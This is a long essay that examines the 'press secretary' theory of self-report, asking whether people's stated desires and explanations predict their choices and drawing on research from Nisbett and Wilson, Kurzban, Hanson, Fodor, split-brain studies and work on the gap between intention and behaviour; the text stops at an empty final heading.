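# The "press secretary" view of self-report, and whether stated desires predict behaviour

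## Saying, wanting and choosing

Self-report is anything a person says about their own wants, reasons, traits or plans. Opinion polls, market research, personality tests and most psychotherapy depend on it, and psychologists, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how far to trust it. The press secretary view, one of the more sceptical positions, holds that the mental system which speaks for a person explains and defends decisions that other systems made. People who accept this view usually advise discounting what people say they want and watching what they choose.

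Campaigns decide where to spend money partly from what people tell pollsters they will do. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that the case for or against a lower speed limit depends on how people value a longer life. If people's answers are systematically wrong, the error affects such decisions, as well as the choices of anyone who plans a career by asking themselves what they want.

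### Four explanations of one gap

A man says that he wants to cook at home, and he orders takeaway five nights a week. At least four explanations fit these facts, so an observer cannot tell from them alone whether to believe his words or his behaviour, or even whether the two conflict.

He may be lying. Cooking sounds healthy and thrifty, and perhaps the friend who asked him cooks every night. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that others will approve of social desirability bias. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the earliest and most frequently cited of the response biases. To reduce it, a researcher can promise anonymity, disguise the purpose of the question, or measure something the man cannot control, such as his heart rate. The last two methods have a disappointing record. Many of the bodily signals turned out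 to track arousal rather than liking, and Ajzen and colleagues report that in the few studies that compared the methods, plain questions predicted behaviour better than disguised ones.

Or he may answer sincerely but be mistaken about what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) retells the philosopher Krista Lawlor's example of how this could happen. A woman named Katherine stands by her son's crib and the words "have another" run through her head. She cannot tell from them whether she longs for a second child or is daydreaming. So she imagines a newborn in her arms, notices that the thought makes her happy, and concludes that she does want one. The man could likewise imagine an evening of chopping onions and notice how he feels. Better self-inquiry or observation by somebody else could correct his mistake, but anonymity would not, because he is hiding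 nothing. This kind of ignorance is more plausible for some wants than for others. The Philosophers' Magazine's *What Do You Really Want?* separates mundane self-knowledge from "substantial" self-knowledge of character, values and fundamental desires. The man is unlikely to be wrong that he fancies a curry tonight, but he could more easily be wrong that cooking matters to him.

A man who says he wants to cook may keep buying takeaways because of his circumstances. He might get home at nine, after the shops have shut, to a kitchen with one working ring. The psychologist Tom Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* tells a story about an economist and a friend who walk past a sports car dealership. The friend says he would like one of the cars, and the economist replies that he wouldn't, because he would already have bought one if he did. But the friend meant that he would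 like one if he had the money. Stafford takes a harsher case from the writer Tom Slee, in which a walker falls down a well in remote country and his companion offers to throw him a rope for a million dollars. The walker pays, but his choice shows only that he prefers paying to dying. If the man who buys takeaways is in a much milder version of this position, he needs a new cooker or an earlier shift, and questioning him or watching what he eats more closely won't show what he would do if he had them.

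Finally, he may want both things, but want the takeaway more when he chooses. According to the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A person can have that disposition and still not act on it, because something else attracts them more at the time. The encyclopedia's example is Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and is not willing to go out for one.

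Research on food suggests that this is common. *Do habits always override intentions?*, a study of unhealthy snacking, recorded how often people ate 21 kinds of snack over two weeks. Habit and the intention to avoid snacks each predicted how much they ate, and the two were only weakly opposed, so at least some participants probably had both. The study relies on an account of motivation in which people do whatever they most want or need to do at each moment. It could not test that account directly because it had only two-week totals.

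*Positive associations between day-level physical activity and healthy eating* is a daily diary study in which participants in a health promotion course reported what they intended to do and what they did. Their healthy eating fell short of their intentions on 66% of days, and the average shortfall was about 10 points on a scale with its midpoint at 50. They had joined a health course, so they probably did want to eat well, and they reported the shortfall themselves, which people don't do when they are trying to look good. Someone in this position can prepare for the moment of choice by buying groceries at noon, when cooking appeals to them, or by deleting a food delivery app before they get hungry.

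Real cases will mix these. A man can exaggerate a little, be tired, and want two things at once. But the explanations do come apart under testing:

- If he is lying, he will give a different answer when he thinks nobody can trace it to him.
- If circumstances stop him, a new cooker and a free evening will change his dinners and leave his answer alone.
- If he wants both, his answer should drift with the hour, and at noon he might even pay for something that blocks the app at eight.
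- If he does not know what he wants, none of this makes much difference. He gives the same answer in private, he gets his free evenings, and he still orders in.

The press secretary view requires something like a sincere speaker who is badly informed. A gap between what people say they want and what they do is therefore weak evidence for the view, because lying, circumstance and conflicting desires can all produce the same gap.

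### The terms

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose when the answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from the person's actual choices. Stafford illustrates both with someone who talks at length about composers and concertos while his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against always treating what people do as the truth and what they say as pretension. People who believe that life is priceless sometimes fail to wear a seatbelt, and it would be odd to conclude that they care little about dying when they may not have been paying attention.

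An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable reaction to something. Ajzen and colleagues separate attitudes to a thing, such as home cooking, from attitudes to performing a specific behaviour, such as cooking this Tuesday after work. The field learned to make this distinction after early studies failed to predict behaviour from attitudes. In 1969 the psychologist Wicker reviewed the studies that compared the two, found correlations that were rarely above .30 and often near zero, and more or less called for psychologists to abandon the concept of attitude. Ajzen and colleagues trace the early failures to investigators measuring a general attitude and then testing it against a single act. General attitudes correlate well with patterns of behaviour across many acts, but poorly with any one of them. By that standard, a fair test of the man's fondness for home cooking would include the recipes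 he saves, the Sunday lunches he makes and what he does on holiday, as well as what he does on weeknights.

An intention is a stated plan to do a particular thing, such as "I'll cook on Thursday", as distinct from a liking or a wish, such as "I'd like to cook more". In *Beyond the cross‐section*, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) set out the usual standard that the intention and the behaviour should match in target, action, context and time. If they don't match, researchers will underestimate how closely the two are related. For example, if a man says "I want to cook at home" and then orders five takeaways in a week, his behaviour doesn't contradict his statement, though it would contradict "I will cook every weeknight".

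A reason-report is a person's account of why they chose something, as distinct from a report of what they want. Someone who says "I ordered because I was tired" is claiming that tiredness caused the choice. They could be wrong about that even if they were tired and did order.

### Wanting, explaining and forecasting

Self-report raises three questions: whether people know what they want, why they chose as they did, and what they will do. Arguments about self-report often use evidence on one to draw a conclusion about another.

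The best-known case is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one of its studies, people explained their preference for a product by its quality, although the products were identical and position apparently drove the choice. These people did not know why they preferred the product, but the study does not show that they were wrong about which one they preferred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson acknowledged in 2002 that the findings apply to the unconscious sources of decisions, and that people do have privileged access to the cause of a response when the conscious self causes it.

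Some philosophers would not draw so firm a line between wants and reasons. Peter Carruthers argues that a single "mindreading" system, which evolved for understanding other people, also works out what we believe and desire by interpreting the feelings and inner speech that reach it. If he is right, we also infer what we want, and whatever distorts our explanations could distort our reports of our desires too. His critics reply that rational people have direct access to their own attitudes, or that someone who needs to interpret their own desires is already alienated from them. The 1977 experiments do not show which side is right.

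Forecasts of one's own behaviour can also be wrong because of circumstances outside the speaker. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, describes an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. Students who only heard about the situation put their own chance of helping at roughly 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected other students' rate of helping to fall from 72% alone to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the spill, the actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. The students may have been right that they would want to help, but they didn't expect other people's inaction to affect them, although they could see that it would affect everyone else. Dunning argues that people give too much weight to their own intentions and too little to their circumstances.

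So the takeaway man could know that he wants to cook and still wrongly predict that he will, because he forgets how hungry he will be at nine. He could also predict correctly ("I'll order in again, I always do") without knowing why he does it.

### Three senses of "predict"

Whether stated desires predict behaviour depends on what they are meant to predict. They can predict an amount, if people who say they will pay £6 do pay £6. They can predict who will pay more than others, if those who say they would pay more do so. Or they can predict which option a person will choose, if she picks the one she says she prefers.

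Suppose three people each say how much a box of ingredients for cooking at home and a takeaway meal are worth to them. All three double their true figure for the box, because cooking sounds virtuous, and answer truthfully about the takeaway.

| | Cooking box: says | Cooking box: would pay | Takeaway: says | Takeaway: would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £8 | £4 | £6 | £6 |
| Ben | £12 | £6 | £9 | £9 |
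| Cara | £16 | £8 | £12 | £12 |

For the cooking box alone, the average stated price is £12, twice the average real price of £6. Still, the stated prices rank people in the correct order, and their correlation with what people would actually pay is exactly 1. A shop that set its price from this survey would sell nothing, but it could use the survey to identify Cara as the customer who would pay the most.

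All three people say they value the box more than the takeaway, but all three would pay more for the takeaway. Each person's stated ranking of the products is therefore backwards, even though their answers rank the three people correctly for each product. If Ben instead gave his true price for the box while Ana said £8 and Cara said £4, the average would be exactly right but the ranking of people would be reversed.

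Voting studies show that people's predictions about themselves can be too high overall and still help distinguish voters from non-voters. In one study that Dunning describes, 90% of eligible students said they would vote in a US presidential election, and 61% did. In one of his group's voting studies, people's predictions about themselves correlated at .51 with what they did, so they separated voters from non-voters moderately well. Defenders of self-report should be more worried that other students, who had five pieces of information about each person, predicted almost as well, with a correlation of .48.

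A total can also be more accurate than the individual answers behind it, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 pre-election interviews to official turnout records. Many people who said they would vote did not, and many who said they would not vote did. Past voting predicted turnout better than people's own forecasts. The forecasts also misrepresented the make-up of the electorate. Actual voters were older, more partisan and more likely to be White than non-voters, but people who said they would vote were similar to people who said they would not.

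We can compare the strength of one person's desires across occasions as well as across options, but a correlation across people can mislead us about whether that person acts more when the desire is stronger. Jekauc and colleagues point out that people with stronger intentions may exercise more on average, even if a given person doesn't exercise more in the weeks when their own intention is stronger. Someone with a settled habit goes to the gym regardless. This matters because, in one study they cite, about half of the variance in intentions to exercise and over three quarters of the variance in daily activity lay within individuals rather than between them.

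Researchers can test the within-person link directly. *Self-regulatory moderators of the intention–behavior gap in physical activity* reports on 228 young adults who wore wrist accelerometers and answered hourly prompts about whether they intended to be active in the next hour. In 13 of the 14 statistical models, people moved more in the hour after they reported a stronger intention than was usual for them. Intentions therefore helped predict which hours were more active, but the result doesn't show whether anybody moved as much as they had planned. The takeaway man might be similar. If he cooks two nights a week and orders in on the rest, those two could well be the nights when he sounded most sure at five o'clock that he would cook.

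## The press secretary argument, premise by premise

A White House press secretary defends decisions that other people made, sometimes without knowing how they made them. Scott McClellan, George W. Bush's press secretary, insisted that the president's adviser Karl Rove had nothing to do with the leak of a CIA officer's name. It later came out that Rove was involved. *The cognitive architecture of bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that Rove had probably lied to McClellan, who repeated the lie in good faith. According to the post, the conscious, talking part of every person is in McClellan's position.

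### From spokesman to press secretary

The idea grew out of an older comparison between the mind and a government. In *Speaking for our selves*, an essay on multiple personality disorder, Humphrey and Dennett (1989) asked how a person can act coherently if no supervisor sits inside the brain. They compared the person to the United States. The country has memories, likes and dislikes, but a visitor to Washington who asked for Mr American Self would find only institutions such as the Treasury, the courts and the Defense Department, each working fairly independently. The country also has a president, who represents its parts to one another and is its "spokesman" to other nations. Humphrey, a psychologist, and Dennett, a philosopher, thought a person may need such a figurehead to deal with other people. The figurehead might not make the decisions, but nothing in the comparison gives him a particular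 reason to mislead anybody.

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, compared the conscious self to a president briefed by his cabinet. Thousands of officials collect and sift the information behind each briefing, and he can't know what most of them did. But he still gives the orders, so he knows what he has decided, whereas a press secretary would have to learn it from someone else. If the conscious self is like this president, a woman can't say how her brain recognises a face, but she can say what she has decided to do.

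Jason Weeden, who according to Econlib (2007) wrote the Overcoming Bias post, rejects the presidential comparison outright. He recalls using the press secretary analogy in a paper he wrote in the mid or late 1990s. By the time of the post, which Econlib quoted in January 2007, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Robert Kurzban were using the analogy too.

Kurzban and Athena Aktipis set out the academic version of the idea in 2007. They started from modules, mental systems that each specialise in one function and process only some of the information held in the brain. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a standard example of this limit, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends. It still looks longer after you have measured both, so the system that estimates length seems not to use what you know. Kurzban and Aktipis proposed that one set of modules, which they called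 the social cognitive interface, functions to influence what other people believe about one's traits, abilities and prospects. The contents of these modules have to be plausible, because a claim nobody believes has no effect, but they don't have to be accurate or agree with the contents of other modules. A man could therefore have a flattering estimate of his cooking in the system he talks with, and a realistic one in the system that decides whether to invite eight people to dinner.

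Kurzban's 2010 book, *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, explains why such a system might have evolved. People choose friends and allies partly for what they expect to get from them, but qualities such as loyalty are hard to judge from outside, so people benefit when others slightly overestimate them. Health matters too, because a healthy friend is more likely to live long enough to return favours. Kurzban uses this to explain why people avoid learning that they have a serious and untreatable illness, because they could do nothing about it and might accidentally reveal it. Dread would also explain this avoidance.

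Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson then applied the metaphor to ten areas of life, including medicine, education and conversation, in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). Hanson gives one reason for the bias in *Robin Hanson*, an episode of the podcast Ideas Having Sex. Many social norms concern motives, so hitting someone on purpose is a worse offence than hitting them by accident. People therefore often need to offer an innocent motive, and they can do so more convincingly if they don't know the real one. The metaphor is still in use. Kurzban discussed his book in 2025 on the Quillette podcast episode *The Modular Mind*, and his newsletter has since published a guest essay that retells the comparison.

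### The five steps

These writers differ in emphasis, but their case against self-report has roughly this form:

1. The systems that speak for a person are distinct from the systems that settle what the person does.
2. The speaking systems have limited information about how those choices come about.
3. The speaking systems have the function of persuading listeners, within the bounds of what listeners will find plausible.
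4. So what people say they want is poor evidence of what moves them.
5. So researchers should measure choices instead.

Step 2 is the least controversial. Cosmides and Tooby accept a version of it while keeping the conscious self as president. They argue that people suffer from "instinct blindness": abilities such as seeing, speaking and falling in love work so smoothly that we don't notice there is anything to explain. The usual evidence that people explain their choices without knowing the causes comes from experiments on split-brain patients and the 1977 studies by Nisbett and Wilson. But someone can be ignorant of the causes without wishing to impress anyone, so evidence for step 2 is not by itself evidence for step 3.

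An anecdote in Kulkarni's guest essay, *The Computational Case for Hypocrisy*, shows what step 3 adds. Kulkarni describes eating chocolate cake at the fridge while on a strict low-carb diet. When his wife walked in, he told her that he was going for a run later and needed the glucose. He says he didn't know about the run until he heard himself mention it. This is a rationalisation, a reason constructed after the act, and it served him better than "I wanted cake" would have. A merely uninformed speaker would have no reason to choose an excuse that made him look athletic. A single self-reported anecdote proves little, though, and many people in his position would have said that they wanted cake.

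"Plausible" in step 3 can mean something weaker than "convincing". Hanson gives the example of people who drink alcohol in the street from a brown paper bag. The police know what is in the bag, since hardly anyone drinks anything else that way, but the bag gives them an excuse not to make an arrest they don't want to make. A stated motive can work similarly, even if the wife doesn't believe in the run, as long as she would rather not argue about it.

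Step 5 compares people's words with their choices as evidence of their motives, so showing that self-report is unreliable isn't enough to support it. Choices could be even worse evidence. Weeden says the best anyone can do, even with their own motives, is to form hypotheses from what the person does together with general knowledge of why people do such things.

Inferring motives from behaviour depends heavily on general knowledge, as Hanson's treatment of medicine illustrates. He describes randomised experiments in which people given free medical care used more of it than people who had to pay, but were not substantially healthier. Hanson presents this as one of the puzzles that make sense if people use medicine largely to show that they care about each other. But a patient who believes that a treatment works will ask for it because he wants to get well, even if he is wrong about the treatment.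 To infer his motive from his choice, an observer also has to know what he believed, and the obvious way to find out is to ask him.

### From reasons to wants

The first three steps mostly concern reasons and traits, while step 4 concerns wants. Kurzban and Aktipis wrote about how people represent their abilities and prospects, and Hanson's norms apply to explanations of what somebody did. A person could be wrong about why she wants to move to Leeds, and overestimate how well she will do there, and still want to move.

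In Hanson's interview, for example, the host, Chris Kaufman, says he started his podcast because he finds certain ideas interesting and enjoys talking about them, and he asks for the less flattering story. Hanson replies that Kaufman's account isn't exactly wrong, because he does love it. But the account leaves out why an animal would love such a thing. Hanson's answer is that abstract conversation lets people show potential allies how much they know. If Hanson is right, Kaufman reported accurately what he wanted but missed why he wanted it. Someone could still have relied on what he said to predict whether he would accept an invitation to talk about ideas for an hour.

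There are ways to bridge the gap. On Carruthers's theory, people work out their own desires by interpreting themselves, which would put wants and reasons in the same position. Listeners also judge people by what they want. A father who says he wants to see more of his children makes a better impression than one who says he wants to see less of them, so a system that functions to make good impressions would do so better by adjusting the want as well as the reasons. Some statements also explain a choice and claim a desire at once, such as "I go to the gym to be healthy." If the speaker mostly goes to be seen there, he has misdescribed what he wants. Kulkarni's run shows that the same pressure can produce an intention, although he might well have gone, having told his wife he would.

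These are reasons to expect that the distortion also affects what people say they want, but they don't show that it does, or by how much. To find out, researchers have to compare what people say they want with some independent measure of what they want. Experiments on how people explain their choices don't make that comparison.

The size of the distortion matters because people draw conclusions of very different strength from the argument. The mildest is that people's reports of their reasons are unreliable, so an employer shouldn't put much weight on the reasons people give in exit interviews for leaving. Steps 1 and 2 would be enough for that. A stronger conclusion is that stated wants are biased, with people overstating the wants that others admire and understating the rest. This needs step 3 and some evidence that the bias extends to wants. The most extreme is that stated wants carry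 no information about choice, so knowing what somebody says she wants never improves a guess about what she will do.

Bias alone doesn't support the extreme conclusion, because inflated answers can still rank people correctly, as Ana, Ben and Cara's did for the cooking box. It also fits badly with step 3. People who know a speaker can usually see some of what he does, so if his statements have to stay plausible to them, those statements must bear some relation to his behaviour. And if stated wants were uninformative, listeners would learn to ignore them, and a system for influencing listeners through speech would be useless. The theory therefore predicts that stated wants are informative enough for people to keep listening to them.

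Some of the language in this literature still suggests the extreme version. Weeden writes that you can't trust your own introspection and that your conscious self "doesn't really make many important decisions". Hanson is more careful when the interviewer presses him. He accepts that the motives people cite for going to school or to the doctor are real, and says the dispute is about how large they are relative to other motives. When asked for a figure, he suggests that perhaps 80% of human behaviour makes sense as signalling, by which he means doing things with some concern for how they will look. He offers this as a guess in conversation and gives no method for measuring it. Even if the figure is right, the stated motives could still matter a great deal, because someone can choose a degree both to impress employers and to learn chemistry.

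Hanson also mentions in passing that people use language to order pizzas and to direct cars into parking spaces. When the man who says he wants to cook rings the curry house and asks for a lamb bhuna, he is reporting a want, and the report is accurate because he gains nothing by misleading the restaurant. Since the order determines what he eats, it isn't a stated preference in the technical sense, but it shows that the part of him that talks can find out what he wants when the information is useful.

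### Lying, self-deception and honest guessing

Suppose a friend asks the same man why he keeps ordering in, and he says that work has been exhausting, when the real reason is that he finds cooking dull. If he knows this, he is lying. According to the press secretary view, he believes his answer, which is a confabulation, or a false explanation that he doesn't know he has invented.

People, including Hanson, often call this self-deception. The word suggests that one self knows the truth and hides it from itself, which is hard to make sense of because that self would have to both know the truth and not know it. Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with "self-deception"*, accepts that being wrong can be an advantage in dealing with other people, but doubts that there is a self to deceive. If the system that talks never had the information, nobody hid it. Weeden similarly thinks the term understates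 the problem, because it implies that you are talking to an integrated person who has made a mistake.

A reader who commented on Weeden's post objected that it restated a familiar theory of self-deception. The philosopher Donald Davidson had already argued that self-deception and weakness of will only make sense if we think of the agent as divided. The reader has a point, since both theories put the truth in one part of the mind and the denial in another. But Davidson divided the mind to explain irrationality, while Weeden and Kurzban think the mind is normally divided, even when a person gives a sensible account of a sensible choice.

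The rival hardest to tell apart from the press secretary is a neutral interpreter, a system that also lacks inside information and fills the gap with a guess, but has no stake in the answer. It would explain the takeaways much as a stranger would, from common knowledge about why people order food. Tired people do order takeaways, so "I've been tired" is a reasonable guess as well as a respectable excuse. Both accounts include steps 1 and 2, and both predict confabulation, but they differ over whether the mistakes should tend to favour the speaker. A neutral interpreter should sometimes embarrass the speaker for no reason ("I suppose I'm just greedy", from a man who was only tired), while a press secretary should rarely do so. Evidence that people invent explanations therefore favours the press secretary only if the inventions are shown to be self-serving, which is what experiments on self-deception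 try to establish.

### Where the distortion should be largest

Advocates of the view need a prediction that could turn out false, because they have a ready explanation for anyone who disagrees with them. Weeden worries that most people, including most scientists, will have press agencies with a strong motive to deny the unflattering truth. Hanson says people most resist his claims about whatever they hold most sacred. Both writers may be right, but people would also resist these claims if they were false. The Econlib page that praises Weeden's post opens by quoting Hanson's warning that we are not critical enough of theories about why the other side is biased.

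Step 3 does imply a testable pattern. Whether a flattering claim is worth making depends on how easily listeners can check it, and how much the speaker can gain from it depends on how much they care. Suppose he gains *b* if listeners accept the claim and loses *c* if they catch him out, which happens with probability *p*. He gains on average if (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc*, or equivalently if *p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 30, he gains on average as long as listeners catch him less than a quarter of the time. If they catch him a tenth of the time, his average gain is 6. If listeners care twice as much, so that *b* is 20 and *c* is 60, the threshold is still a quarter, but his average gain when they catch him a tenth of the time rises to 12.

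The speaker doesn't have to do this calculation. Natural selection could have favoured systems that behave as if they did it, or children could learn which excuses work. Either way, distortion should be greatest where listeners care about the answer and cannot check it. A man has little scope to exaggerate his height to people who are looking at him, and little reason to misreport his favourite pizza topping. He has more scope and more reason to misreport whether he would be faithful or why he left his last job. For the wish to cook, it depends on the listener. A new girlfriend who hasn't seen his kitchen might care and can't check, while the flatmate who takes out the recycling can see how many takeaway trays are in it.

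If people believe their own flattering accounts of themselves, they may give the same answer to an anonymous questionnaire as to a girlfriend, so an answer that doesn't change in private is not evidence against the press secretary view. Comparing topics that are easy to check with topics that are hard to check would be a better test than comparing audiences. But a neutral interpreter would also do badly on topics that nobody can check, because nobody corrects his mistakes there. To support the press secretary view over a neutral interpreter, a study would have to show that errors in the speaker's favour grow as listeners care more, even when the difficulty of checking stays the same.

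### Does the argument need a mind made of modules?

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to establish the idea of modules, reviewed Kurzban's book for the London Review of Books in 2011 under the headline "Fire the Press Secretary". Fodor thought that some systems, chiefly in perception, are modular, but he did not accept massive modularity, the thesis that practically the whole mind consists of modules with nobody in charge. He thought Kurzban's arguments for it failed.

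One of those arguments starts from the fact that preferences depend on context. Someone may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not while drinking tea. If the mind consulted a list of preferences before acting, the list would need an entry for every combination of thing and circumstance and would never end. Kurzban proposes instead that modules switch on and off with the circumstances. Fodor calls this a bookkeeping error, because each entry on the list now needs its own module, including one for coffee in the morning, so the number of modules grows as fast as the number of preferences they were supposed to explain.

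A defender of modules could answer that modules combine. Ten modules that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states, so a modest number of modules, for thirst, tiredness, the time of day and so on, might generate a very large number of preferences without a separate module for each. But then something has to combine their outputs, and Fodor's other objection applies to that step.

People can usually combine two beliefs to reach a conclusion. A man who believes that the shops shut at eight and that it is now nine will conclude that he can't buy onions. If each belief sits in a separate module with no access to the other, nothing in his head can draw that conclusion. Fodor argues that this takes an executive, a system that can find any two beliefs and combine them. Without one, he says, we can't explain why our inferences are so often rational, why our behaviour is coherent, or why our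 actions tend to succeed. He adds that Kurzban's explanation of contradictory beliefs would apply to many compatible ones too. If no single system holds both a belief and its denial, then probably no single system holds both beliefs in many compatible pairs either.

Humphrey and Dennett had answered part of this in advance. A termite colony builds elaborate mounds, organises foraging and raids its neighbours without any termite following a master plan, so organised, purposeful behaviour doesn't require a supervisor. But a colony has a fairly fixed set of tasks, and Fodor was asking how a person can combine any belief with any other, including two that nobody has combined before. The termite example doesn't explain that, and on this point his objection to massive modularity seems sound.

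It does much less damage to the press secretary argument, which doesn't require massive modularity. Governments have both a president and a press secretary. A mind could likewise have an executive of the kind Fodor wants, which combines beliefs and decides what to do, and a separate system that talks about the results with partial information and a motive to impress. All five steps of the argument could apply to such a mind. Even Cosmides and Tooby, who are as committed to specialised circuits as anybody, say only that the circuits are "frequently" specific to one domain. Fodor also rejects most of Kurzban's evolutionary premises, but the argument doesn't depend on evolution either. A child who learned at the age of four that "it slipped" works better than "I threw it" would have the motive in step 3 even if natural selection hadn't supplied it.

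To defeat step 1, Fodor would have to show that the executive does the talking. His review describes the self as the agent of both inference and behaviour, but he doesn't argue that this same self also answers questions. If it does, then a person who explains a decision is the one who made it. Still, an executive makes step 2 harder to defend for some decisions. If a system can combine any of a person's beliefs to reach a conclusion, those beliefs are not confined to separate modules, and at least some of them should be available to speech. That seems most likely when somebody has deliberated at length. A man who spent a month comparing two job offers and discussed them with his wife every evening can probably say more about why he took one of them than about why he ordered lamb at a restaurant.

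## Do people know how they made a choice?

People can't observe some of their own mental work. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. If you ask people for their mother's maiden name, they answer at once, but if you ask how they found it, they can only say that it came to them. A man who took one job over another can readily explain why, but Step 2 of the press secretary argument implies that such explanations are often guesses, even when they sound like memories. Because a guess can be right, a correct explanation doesn't show that the person remembered the reason. Researchers have therefore had to look for situations in which a guess and a memory would give different answers.

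### The chicken claw and the shovel

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. After the operation, each half still receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, but in most patients only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one of these split-brain patients, known as P.S. He looked at a point in the middle of a screen while they flashed two pictures, too briefly for him to move his eyes. A chicken claw on the right reached the speaking half of his brain, and a snow scene on the left reached the other half. They then showed him a row of pictures and asked him to point to the ones that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

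When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain had no information about the snow, but it had seen the claw and his own hand on the shovel. His explanation fitted both, and he didn't offer it as a guess.

The experiment shows that someone can explain an action fluently and apparently sincerely when the system that speaks has no access to the cause. It doesn't show how often this happens in other people, or how much information about causes normally reaches the system that speaks, because surgeons had cut the main connection between the part of P.S.'s brain that caused the action and the part that explained it. His answer about the chicken shed also doesn't flatter him, so it fits a neutral interpreter at least as well as a press secretary.

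Researchers have since questioned the popular view that split-brain patients have two minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether and roughly where something had appeared on either side of the screen. The patients still couldn't compare items on opposite sides. Other researchers think one half of the brain may pick up hints from movements that the other half starts. This dispute only slightly weakens the chicken claw experiment, which depended on what the pictures showed and not just on where they appeared. But the evidence comes from a handful of unusual patients.

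### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson made the same claim about people with intact brains. They argued that people explain a choice by considering what was around at the time and naming whatever seems a plausible cause, rather than by remembering how they made it. On this theory, people's explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

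In their best-known demonstration, researchers pretended to run a consumer survey in a shopping mall. According to the blog post *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, they asked passers-by to evaluate four different nightgowns and four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to prefer the item on the far right, and among the stockings they chose the right-most pair over the left-most by four to one. They gave reasons such as quality, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position had affected them, they denied it.

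Shoppers can be wrong about the effect of position and still know more about themselves than a stranger does, so Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with those of observers who knew only the public facts of the situation. The observers' explanations were about as accurate. If participants had been remembering what influenced them, they should have done better, and Nisbett and Wilson concluded that there was no need to credit participants with "a fount of privileged knowledge".

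Their other evidence came from experiments in which a situation changed how people behaved. In one, volunteers received painful electric shocks and then agreed to a second round. Those with only a poor reason to continue, the experimenter's idle curiosity, learned faster in that round and had weaker skin responses than those with a good reason. The usual interpretation is that they had persuaded themselves the shocks weren't so bad, but they didn't rate the shocks as significantly less painful. The ratings are weak evidence on their own, since a rating scale may be too crude to pick up a change that a skin sensor detects.

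An experiment by Bem and McConnell gives better evidence. Participants wrote essays against their own views, and their opinions shifted towards the essays, as usually happens under the conditions used. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, participants reported their new opinions, so they knew what they currently thought but had not noticed the change.

### Asking about the wrong cause

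Newell and Shanks reviewed this research in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) and concluded that it contained little convincing evidence of unconscious influence. They thought many studies had measured awareness badly. By their criteria, researchers should ask about information that was relevant to the decision, during the choice or straight after it, and give people the same cues they had when choosing. Pressure to please the experimenter also shouldn't affect the answers.

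Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking study fails on relevance, an objection that goes back to Smith and Miller in 1978. Shoppers usually look at items one at a time from left to right. Suppose a shopper follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last, prefer this one". With four identical pairs, she ends up with the last. Position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked, and she was comparing quality throughout, as she says. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

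If every shopper had followed the rule strictly, all of them would have chosen the right-most pair, but not all of them did. Suppose instead that a shopper who can't tell two pairs apart switches to the new one half the time. She has a 1/2 chance of ending with the fourth pair, since she only has to switch at the last comparison, and a 1/8 chance of ending with the first, since she has to keep it through all three comparisons. The ratio is four to one, as it was in the mall. That may be a coincidence, but it shows that a preference for the right-hand side isn't needed to explain the result.

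The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers on similar grounds. It argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, and that sceptics have confused this process with its causes.

This defence works if we want to know what the shopper was thinking about, since "quality" may be correct. But it fails if we want to know what would have changed her choice. If asked whether she would have picked the same pair had it been on the left, she would presumably say yes, because she thinks that pair is better, and quite often she would be wrong. A shop deciding how to lay out its shelves needs to know what changes people's choices, and so does anyone who wants to change their own habits.

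Newell and Shanks's other objection is that later studies did find that people were better than observers at explaining their own choices. They also reviewed research on experts, where the classic findings seemed to show poor self-knowledge. In one study, 13 professional stockbrokers chose stocks and then said how much each of eight factors had mattered to them. Their answers correlated at only .34 with the importance that researchers inferred from their choices.

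Some of that gap may come from the researchers' methods. The experts typically gave their ratings only once, at the end of a long series of judgments. The cases could also be unnatural. A doctor who uses weight and blood pressure interchangeably, because they usually go together, may rate both as very important. If the experimenter invents patients in whom the two are unrelated, and the doctor uses weight for some and blood pressure for others, the analysis will show that he relied only moderately on each.

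Experts do better when they only have to recognise their own way of judging. Harries and colleagues had doctors decide whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering and other drugs to 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts and picked the three that looked most like their own way of judging. One chart showed the weights inferred from the doctor's own decisions, and the other 11 showed other doctors' weights. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so they had some knowledge of how they judged, but it was limited.

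### Explaining a choice that somebody else made for you

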